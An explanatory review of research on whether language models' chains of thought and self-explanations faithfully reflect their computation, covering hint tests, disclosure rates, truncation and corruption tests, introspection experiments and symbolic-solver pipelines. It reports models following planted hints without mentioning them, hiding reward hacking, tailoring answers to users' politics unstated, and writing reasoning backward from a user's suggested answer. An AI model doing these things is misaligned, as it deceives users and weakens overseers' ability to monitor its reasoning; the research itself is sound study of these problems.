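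When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the answer. Swapping its direction for that of "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This result is partly expected, because the lens picks directions by their effect on output words. The team therefore split the usual representation of each concept into a part built from up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the first put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. The 5 percent fell to zero when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

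The team compares these directions to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens is useful for explanation because it can show intermediate steps that never appear in the output. For example, while the model copied a sentence about a painting and computed 3² − 2 silently, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

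But the model also uses information that the lens does not show. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and correctly predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top words in the lens. It appeared there only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

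## The model's own account of its reasoning

A model can also describe its reasoning in its own output, which anyone can read without access to its activations. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it to work the answer out. A reason given after the answer, such as a reply to "Why did you choose C?", cannot have affected that answer. A report on an internal state, such as "I am thinking about the ocean", is a claim about the model's activations. These three kinds of account need separate tests, because a model might be reliable at one and not the others.

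### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test a chain of thought by planting a known influence in the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would mention the hint.

Suppose she tries this on 200 questions:

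| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| The model chose C even without the hint | 20 |
| It kept an answer other than C | 130 |
| It switched to an option other than C | 10 |
| It switched to C | 40 |

If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 switches to C, the disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. This rate excludes the other 160 questions because the hint had no visible effect on them. A separate measure, the share of all responses with a hidden influence, is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent, because the model followed the hint without mentioning it 30 times.

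The hint may not have caused all 40 switches, since any change to a prompt can change an uncertain answer. Ten answers switched to the two remaining options, about five to each, so perhaps five of the switches to C would also have happened with an irrelevant extra line. If the chain of thought never mentions the hint in those five, it mentions the hint in 10 of the 35 answers that the hint influenced, or 29 percent.

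Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but was never mentioned in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers in this 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in their scoring, they mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

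### What counts as disclosure

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 questions and several types of hint. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then compared different ways of judging whether the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint. One method searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

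| Source of the hinted answer | Influenced cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
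| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two columns describe the same text but differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. There, the phrase search and panel found disclosure in 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet found disclosure in only two cases that they rejected. The model might write "the professor thinks it's C, but let me check" and then build an independent-looking argument for C, mentioning the hint without acknowledging that the answer depended on it.

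The choice of judge also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 94.8 or 74.8 percent, depending on the method, compared with 39 percent in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap between the studies partly to his more explicit hints, and says that the model may also have changed. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the exact hint and judge, although comparisons within one study are more useful. With Sonnet as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had no strong relationship to size.

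Someone who reads only the final answer will learn much less than someone who also reads the reasoning. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it found mentions in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

Hint tests also require models that follow hints. In Young's experiments, hints changed an average of 20 to 45 percent of answers, depending on the model. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than the company's earlier models, and hardly at all in some settings. Rarely following hints is good for accuracy, but it leaves few cases in which to check the reasoning.

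### Preferences the model picks up

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested clues subtler than a professor's opinion on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The model had to respond to a scenario such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the prompt also revealed, for example, whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

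The team counted only chains of thought that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not those that merely mentioned it. In all 15 models, such statements were more common when the information came from the user than when the same text came from a tool, and more common for plain summaries than for raw material. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

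A low disclosure rate matters less if a model rarely follows the preference at all, so the team also calculated how often this happened without a stated decision:

unstated share = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − disclosure rate)

If a model's answers match in 80 percent of cases and it discloses half of those matches, its unstated share is 40 percent. A model that matches in 10 percent of cases and discloses a fifth of them has an unstated share of 8 percent. The problem is smaller in the second model, despite its lower disclosure rate, because its answers match much less often. In the experiment, the unstated share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages.

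These figures probably overstate how much influence goes unreported. Each scenario had two sides, so a model that chose at random would match the planted preference about half the time. The average matching rates across the four conditions were between 43 and 58 percent, so many matches could be coincidences, with no influence to report. The team counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the planted information, but these could still include coincidental matches. If information from tools influenced fewer answers than information from users, that would explain part of the gap between the two.

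Asking models for better reasoning text did not reliably help. Telling them to attribute every relevant fact to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at disclosing the user's information. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

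Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers from eight models, each the largest in its family. Given one tailored and one untailored response, it scored the tailored one higher 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by 1 to 2 percentage points when the information came from the user, but had no detectable benefit when it came from a tool.

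### Cutting off and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to look for something missing from the model's written reasoning. To find out whether the model used the reasoning it did write, they can change the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model had to work out what share of a population owns at least four TVs, given that 30 percent own a TV and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2 percent.

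The truncation test, which cuts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately, also measures how much each sentence affects the answer. Suppose the probability of "7.2 percent" is 0.20 with no reasoning, 0.25 after a sentence that restates the question, and 0.90 after the multiplication. The restatement then adds 0.05 and the multiplication adds 0.65. These values depend on the order of the sentences, since each one is the change in probability when a sentence is added to the text before it.

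The corruption test inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there. When the team changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67 percent. The question still contained 24 percent, so the model had followed the altered reasoning over the prompt.

Lanham and colleagues summarized both tests on a scale where 0 means that the change never affected the answer:

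| Questions | Truncation | Corruption | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On algebra, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three of the easier science sets, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so the answer was usually determined before the model wrote any reasoning. On most tasks, the answers of larger, more capable models depended less on the chain of thought.

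The team also tested whether the benefit came from something other than the meaning of the text. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave the model as many tokens to compute with but did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Both results come from a 2023 model that had not been trained to reason at length, so they may not hold for current models.

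An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning was false, because a model may work out the answer at once and then correctly write out the steps that led to it. Lanham and colleagues accept that such text can be faithful. If the answer does change, the model used the text, but the text can still misstate where a step came from. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case with an attribution graph. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the answer was therefore 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. Changing the 0.8 would probably have changed the answer, even though the model had written the steps in the reverse of their real order.

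### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

No text of reasonable length can list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. On three small models, a hint test classed at least 80 percent of the answers influenced by the hint as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one, so the reasoning had played some part in the answers that changed.

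They also tested individual reasoning steps by training the model to forget one and checking whether its answer changed when it responded without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that mattered. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, in that replacing the text had more effect and forgetting steps had less. This disagreement supports their view that no single test captures faithfulness, but it also makes it harder to say that any given chain of thought is faithful.

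The evidence from repeated sampling is weaker than it looks. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 chains of thought from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the hint close to 90 percent of the time. If each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance for 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. A reader who sees one response would still usually see no mention of the hint. When the hint was in metadata, extra samples made little difference, so chance alone does not explain the omission there.

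Mediation analysis provides a better argument. It separates the influence that passes through the reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. Suppose the model chooses C with probability 0.1 without the hint and 0.7 with it. The researcher removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the probability of C is now 0.5, then 0.4 of the total increase of 0.6 passed through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of a hint's influence can pass through the reasoning even when the text never mentions the hint, which shows that the reasoning can affect the answer. But a one-sided argument for C would have the same effect, and a reader who took it for an impartial one would be misled about why the model chose C.

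Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that such reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Hint experiments support the claim that it is not sufficient, since a reader can't tell from the text alone what it omits. It is also not necessary, because an intervention can show that a word changed an answer even if the model wrote no reasoning. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they note that Barez and colleagues see value in reading chains of thought for signs of bad behavior, as long as other checks support the conclusions.

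METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a narrative. A model given the clue "the answer is C" can copy the letter without writing anything about the clue. If the clue is a long calculation whose result identifies the right option, the model may have to write out the calculation to use it. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

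This explains much of the evidence. Models can tailor an opinion to a user's politics without written calculation, and their written reasoning often didn't mention that they had done so, whereas their algebra answers depended heavily on the written reasoning. To check a single output, a reader can run the model without the reasoning and see whether it can still reach the answer. If it can't, the written steps are more trustworthy, though they may still omit a simple influence that also affected the answer. As models improve, fewer tasks require written reasoning.

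*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways reasoning text could become less reliable as evidence, including training that penalizes suspicious reasoning and accidental use of the text in grading. Training can also make the text more reliable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about the output. This restored most or all of the lost connection between reasoning and output in three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded.

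### Reasons given after the answer

A model asked to explain an earlier answer can reread the conversation, but it may have no record of the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared such an explanation with an attribution graph of the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95 and, when asked how, described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph instead showed two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and another that determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Because the explanation describes a correct way to add, a reader could not tell from it that the model had used a different method.

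Researchers can also plant the cause themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The models then tended to leave Lincoln out of their answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned the inserted thought. They disclosed obviously objectionable thoughts least often. Qwen3-235B disclosed these 17.9 percent of the time and plausible ones much more often. The cause was in text that the model had just processed, so lack of access to its own activations can't explain the omission. It is harder to tell whether the model avoided mentioning the thought or failed to connect it with its answer.

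A different test is whether the stated reason predicts the model's answers on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers no, it did not follow the stated rule. An explanation's precision is the share of such expectations that match the model's answers. Precision was low for the models in the study and did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations.

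Zaman and Srivastava describe methods that change the input first. These insert words that reverse a model's answer, then check whether its new explanation mentions them. Both approaches need only the ability to run the model again. Their shared weakness is that a reason can predict a model's behavior without describing its computation. For example, a model's explanation that it "carried the 1" correctly predicts its answer to almost any addition it gets right, even if it computed the sum another way.

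### Training models to explain their own computations

Ordinary training does little to make a model describe its own computation accurately, because the people who rate its answers can't see that computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used interpretability methods to obtain correct answers for training. They fine-tuned models to describe what a feature responds to, what replacing an internal activation would do, and which parts of an input affected the output. For the last of these, one can remove a phrase from the input, record whether the model's answer changes, and train the model to predict the result.

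After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer questions of this kind that were not in the training data. A model also generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that its own internals gave it an advantage, although similar training could also help a model interpret activations that resemble its own.

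The explanations can only be as good as the method that provides the training answers. If a feature is mislabeled in the training data, the model learns to repeat the error. The removed-phrase example is safer because the result comes directly from running the model. But in that case one could run the experiment again instead of asking for a prediction, so the training is mainly useful when there are too many possible experiments to run.

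### Reports on internal states

Young cites older evidence of self-knowledge from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. This may not require introspection, because a model could learn from examples which questions are difficult. A test of introspection has to change something inside the model that the model could not infer from the conversation.

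Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran such a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He added a concept's direction to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model had to name the concept, and it had to report the injected thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials without an injection.

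Both the detection rate and the false alarm rate are needed, because a model that always claimed to notice an injection would never miss one. The 20 percent detection rate is meaningful because there were no false alarms and guessing would rarely produce the right concept. But zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and even a small rate matters when the state in question is rare. Suppose a concealed aim is active in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and a model reports it 20 percent of the time when it is there and 1 percent of the time when it is not. The model would report 20 of the 100 real cases, miss the other 80, and make 99 false reports, so only about 17 percent of its reports would be true.

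Injected concepts are also artificial. The added vector may be stronger than any activation that ordinary text produces, and noticing a disturbance is different from knowing which of many normal activations led to an answer. The experiment shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but it does not measure how often models correctly explain why they wrote something.

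## Language models that hand problems to a symbolic solver

One way to avoid unfaithful written reasoning is to have a solver or interpreter do the reasoning. The language model only translates the question into formulas or code, and the record of the computation serves as the explanation.

### Four pipelines and their traces

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a Python program for each problem, then ran the program to get the answer. For 2 pens at 3 dollars each and 4 dollars of postage, the program might be `pens = 2 * 3` followed by `total = pens + 4`. The program's trace is the value of each variable, here 6 and then 10. On a benchmark of math word problems, PAL scored 15 percentage points higher than a much larger model that used a chain of thought.

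*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses four formal languages for different types of problem. Facts and if-then rules go to the expert system Pyke. Statements in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", go to the theorem prover Prover9. Ordering puzzles become constraints on numbers, so "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book. Questions from the Law School Admission Test go to Z3, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

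*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only first-order logic and Prover9. The system translates each problem ten times and returns the most common answer. Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu and colleagues) also separates translation from problem solving. Chen's *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) discusses a version in which GPT-4 writes programs in Prolog, a logic programming language.

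| System | Translates into | Computes the answer with | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Python | Python interpreter | Values of the program's variables |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Prolog, in the version Chen discusses | Prolog | Facts and rules that led to the answer |
| Logic-LM | One of four languages | Pyke, Prover9, a constraint solver or Z3 | Chain of rules, proof, or values that satisfy the constraints |
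| LINC | First-order logic, ten times | Prover9 | A proof for each "true" or "false" |

These traces support different claims. If a constraint solver finds an arrangement with the blue book on the far right, this shows that the book can be there. To show that it must be there, the solver has to rule out every other position.

A theorem prover returns "true" if it can prove the conclusion, "false" if it can prove the opposite, and "uncertain" if it can prove neither. An "uncertain" answer therefore comes with no proof. LINC, using GPT-4, returned "uncertain" for 57 percent of the questions in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. A different kind of solver could explain such an answer by finding two situations that fit the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false.

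### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Suppose a text says that people get a driving license if and only if they pass every test. Theory and driving are tests, and Ana passed theory but not driving. Does she get a license? In the formulas below, ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists", → means "if ... then", ↔ means "if and only if", and ¬ means "not".

1. ∀x [License(x) ↔ ∀t (Test(t) → Passed(x, t))]
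2. Test(theory)
3. Test(driving)
4. Passed(ana, theory)
5. ¬Passed(ana, driving)

The proof takes three steps:

- Driving is a test that Ana did not pass (from 3 and 5).
- So Ana did not pass every test.
- So ¬License(ana) (from 1).

The solver answers "false", which is correct. Now suppose the model had written ∃t instead of ∀t in the first formula:

∀x [License(x) ↔ ∃t (Test(t) → Passed(x, t))]

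The solver would then find a different proof:

- If theory is a test, Ana passed it (from 4).
- So there is some t for which Test(t) → Passed(ana, t).
- So License(ana) (from the altered formula).

The answer is now "true". Every step of the proof is valid, and the proof doesn't show the mistake because the solver receives only the formulas. The proof is faithful to what the solver did, but it doesn't explain why the language model chose ∃.

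Some sentences are ambiguous and can be translated into logic in two ways. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) translates the invented sentence "Every dumpus is not red" as a rule that no dumpus is red. By that rule, Stella, who is a dumpus, is not red. But the sentence could also mean that not every dumpus is red, and then nothing follows about Stella's color. A proof based on the first reading doesn't show that the sentence was ambiguous.

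The risk of a translation error grows with the number of premises. If a model translates each premise correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all ten premises right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. For 19 premises, roughly the average in ProofWriter, LINC's second test set, the chance is about 56 percent.

LINC with GPT-4 answered 98.3 percent of the ProofWriter questions correctly. ProofWriter's sentences are short and computer-generated, some premises don't affect the answer, and voting over ten translations can remove occasional mistakes. The translated premises also depend on each other, since each can be correct on its own and still not fit with the rest. Chen describes a case where one premise used the year 1519 and another used "16th century", so the solver could not compare them.

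### How often translations fail

Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's formulas often left out information but rarely added false information. In one problem, people who read a book gain knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The formulas omitted the obvious fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so Prover9 could not determine whether the man was German.

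When information is missing, LINC tends to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" or "false". When it answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for GPT-4 with a chain of thought. But it found only 60 percent of the cases where one of these answers was correct, while GPT-4 found 75 percent. A proof from LINC is therefore better evidence than its failure to find one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 72.5 percent for LINC and 75.3 percent for GPT-4.

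Some formulas don't run because they contain syntax errors. In LINC's experiments, this was true of 13 percent of GPT-4's translations, 24 percent of GPT-3.5's and 38 percent of those by StarCoder+, a smaller open model. When a formula doesn't run, Logic-LM gives the error message to the language model and asks for a corrected version. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Questions | Ran at first | Correct among those | Ran after repair | Correct among those |
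|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic deductions) | 100.0% | 83.2% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 79.6% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 39.8% | 58.8% |

Repair made more formulas run but did not make the answers from those that ran more accurate. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but 17 percent of the answers were wrong. If the solver applied its rules correctly, those errors came from the translation or from the code around the solver. GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 98.8 percent right on the same benchmark.

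An error message can also leave the model to decide what a formula should mean. GPT-4 once wrote Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9 (∧ means "and"), which is invalid because no quantifier covers y. Adding ∃y would make the formula mean that Subway has some rating above 9. Adding ∀y would make it mean that everything is one of Subway's ratings and is above 9. Both are valid formulas. After a repair, the proof applies only to the repaired formula, so a complete explanation should also include the earlier formulas and the error messages.

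Logic-LM falls back on an ordinary chain of thought when its formulas don't run. Without repair, it answered 43.0 percent of AR-LSAT questions correctly. Based on the figures in the table, the solver supplied correct answers to only about 20 percent of all questions (0.326 × 0.600), so more than half of the correct answers came from the fallback and had no symbolic trace.

### Checking what the formulas mean

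LINC translates the question several times and compares the results. This helps with occasional errors, but voting does not correct an error if the model misreads a sentence the same way every time. LINC also counts answers rather than formulas, so several different proofs may lead to the winning answer.

Comparing different methods may be more useful. On FOLIO, at least one of LINC and chain-of-thought prompting was wrong on 74 questions, and both were wrong on 21. Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 questions to be ambiguous or faulty. An answer is more likely to be right when the two methods agree, but their agreement doesn't show that LINC's formulas are correct.

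Formulas can also be tested on cases with known answers. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) describes a system that runs each symbolic translation and keeps it only if the result matches the known answer. A wrong translation can still pass by luck, or because it lost information and the right answer happened to be "uncertain". This method works for training data but not for a new question, for which one can instead invent a small case with a known answer. In the Ana example, someone who passes only one of two tests should not get a license, and running this case would expose the wrong quantifier.

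A second model can translate the formulas back into English without access to the original text, so that someone can compare the two versions. The altered license rule should come back as an odd sentence, such as "there is something that, if it is a test, the person passed." But the model may instead write the more sensible "passes the tests", which would hide the error.

Human reviewers can compare formulas with the text directly, which is easier when the system prints each formula next to its source sentence, as Logic-LM's prompts do. Reviewers have to know logic, and comparing line by line can still miss a fact the text leaves unstated, such as Harry being a person. The error rates above come from running formulas and comparing answers, so they don't measure how many wrong quantifiers a reviewer or a back-translation would catch.

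Some problems may be impossible to translate into a solver's symbolic language without losing information. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this loss as a basic limitation of solver methods, along with their sensitivity to small translation errors and a search that can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity.

### A comparison of two approaches

Chen compared solver pipelines with networks that have logic built into them. For the built-in approach, Chen trained a network in which each neuron learns to act as one of 16 logic gates, such as AND or OR. It reached 78.6 percent accuracy on a small breast cancer dataset, compared with 75.3 percent for an ordinary network. The two networks were about equally accurate on census data.

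In Chen's pipeline, LLM-SS, one language model writes premises for a general-knowledge question, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. A second model translates the premises into the syntax of Clingo, a logic solver, while a filter blocks any token that would break that syntax. Clingo then derives the answer. Chen tested the pipeline on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

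| Method | Model | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Llama2-7B | 60.6% | 0.6% |
| LLM-SS | Llama2-7B and CodeQwen1.5-7B | 54.5% | 1.5% |
| LLM-SS without the filter | Llama2-7B | 48.5% | 17.8% |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | GPT-4 | 54.0% | Not given |

None of the solver systems did well, since guessing would get about half of the questions right. The filter nearly eliminated syntax errors. But if the overall scores count unanswered questions as wrong, accuracy on the answered questions was about 59 percent without the filter and 55 percent with it. As with Logic-LM's repairs, more programs ran, but the ones that ran were no more accurate. The translation model also seems to have changed, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

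Chen attributes the gap between LLM-SS and chain of thought mainly to translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. That is probably part of the reason, but a model that writes a chain of thought can also give the right answer when its stated premises don't support it, which a solver can't do.

Chen concludes that the pipeline is more promising because people can read its reasoning and it keeps the language model's general abilities. The gate network for the breast cancer data had 640 gates, too many for a person to follow as one argument. Chen's preference for the pipeline is based more on argument than on measurement, because no benchmark suited both systems and Chen tested them on different tasks.

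Chen also argues that an opaque translation step is not a fundamental problem, because we call a person's argument logical if the conclusion follows from the premises, without asking how the brain retrieved them. This is a fair way to judge an argument, but it is not enough to explain an output, because the choice of premises may have decided the answer.

### Checking a chain of thought step by step

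A solver can also check reasoning that a language model has already written. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, a paper from August 2026, describe a system that translates each step of a chain of thought into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly. It first checks that the premises and constraints so far can all be true together. It then checks whether the new step follows from them:

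the step follows if (premises ∧ constraints ∧ ¬step) cannot be true

Suppose a chain of thought says that Ana passed the theory test and therefore gets a license. This step fails because the premises could be true without Ana having a license. The system can return a counterexample in which Ana passed the theory test, failed the driving test and has no license. For other failures, it returns a set of contradictory statements or names a missing premise.

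A failed check may also mean that the translation was wrong. The system treats the failure as a translation error if the two translations differ widely, or if the failure disappears after a minor rewrite that is consistent with the text. But both translations normally come from the same model, so they could agree because the model misread the text the same way both times.

On 240 manually checked chains of thought from eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the system had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70.7. It beat a language model judge, a reward model and another method based on a theorem prover. If its precision and recall were equal, about three in ten of its detections would be wrong, and it would miss about three in ten of the cases it was looking for. Removing the step-by-step checks lowered the score the most.

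Cui and colleagues also report that translation errors fell from 20.1 percent to nearly zero over three rounds of feedback, but this counts only syntax failures. Their figures imply that failures of the logical checks fell much less, from about 21 to about 18 percent. Some of these remaining failures could be mistranslations that ran without an error.

The study calls a chain of thought faithful if its answer is correct and it has no detectable defect. This measures whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. A solver can't detect an influence that the text never mentions, whereas a hint test can. A flawed chain of thought may also accurately describe how the model reasoned.

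SymDiag can also send the failed step and the evidence back to the model so the model can correct its reasoning. This improved answers faster than the other kinds of feedback the team tried. But the corrected reasoning is new text, so it can't explain why the model gave its original answer.

### Checking official explanations against the law

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses a solver to check the reasons that officials give for decisions about CalFresh, California's food assistance program. OpenAI's o1 model translates the program's regulations into formulas, then translates the agency's explanation in each case. The solver checks whether the regulations, the explanation, the facts and the decision can all be true together.

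If they can't, the solver returns a conflict set, a group of formulas that contradict each other. In the Ana example, a letter granting her a license would conflict with formulas 1, 3 and 5. That set is minimal because removing any member would resolve the contradiction. One contradiction may have several minimal sets, so Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla warn against treating the result as the one law the agency broke.

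In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. The rule was:

GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → ¬Eligible

The applicant's monthly income was $2,678.41, above the $2,082 limit, so the explanation for finding him ineligible passed the solver's check. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the section of the regulations that contains the income limit.

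The evaluation used 50 cases from public records of appeals, and each was also tested with the decision reversed. The solver gave the expected result about 98 percent of the time. It was less accurate at naming the right regulation, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

Reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, so these results may not extend to subtler faults, such as a letter that cites the wrong rule. In the San Diego case, the agency's explanation also became a formula of the same form as the regulation, so the reversed decision would have contradicted the explanation even without the regulation.

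Passing the check is also weak evidence that the law supports a decision. The income rule specifies who is ineligible but not who is eligible, so on its own it would be consistent with refusing benefits to someone who earns $1,000 a month. A stricter test would leave out the agency's explanation, add the opposite decision to the law and the facts, and look for a contradiction. A contradiction would show that the law and the facts require the original decision.

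The result also depends on which numbers enter the formulas. The hearing record gives an ordinary income limit of $1,354 for one person and $2,082 for households with a special eligibility status. The man's income was above both, but the choice of limit would matter for someone who earned $1,700. Even a legally sound letter may not give the real cause of a decision, because the agency's software could have rejected the applicant for another reason. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla state explicitly that they check the justification and not the process behind it.

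### Turning proofs into prose

Few people can read a formal proof, so some systems have a language model rewrite it in ordinary language. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes one that turns a solver's formal chain into a short explanation. The system can also relax the logical constraints when the translation into logic contains errors or the question has no unique answer. A reader then needs to know which constraints it relaxed, because the answer may not follow from the original formulas.

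Rewriting the solver's proof adds another step that can go wrong. The model may leave out a premise, change "some" to "all", or add a reason that isn't in the proof. The solver's guarantee covers the proof but not the rewritten text.

Medical rules in Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Δ1-LLM*, show how misleading the prose can be. According to the rules, an infection tends to raise the white blood cell count, a high count often comes with fever, and a patient with both fever and infection typically needs antibiotics. These rules don't contradict each other, since a patient can have all four conditions. But the system extracts only the names of the conditions and puts them into a fixed template. With two conditions, the template would be:

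- infection
- infection → high white cell count
- ¬(infection ∧ high white cell count)

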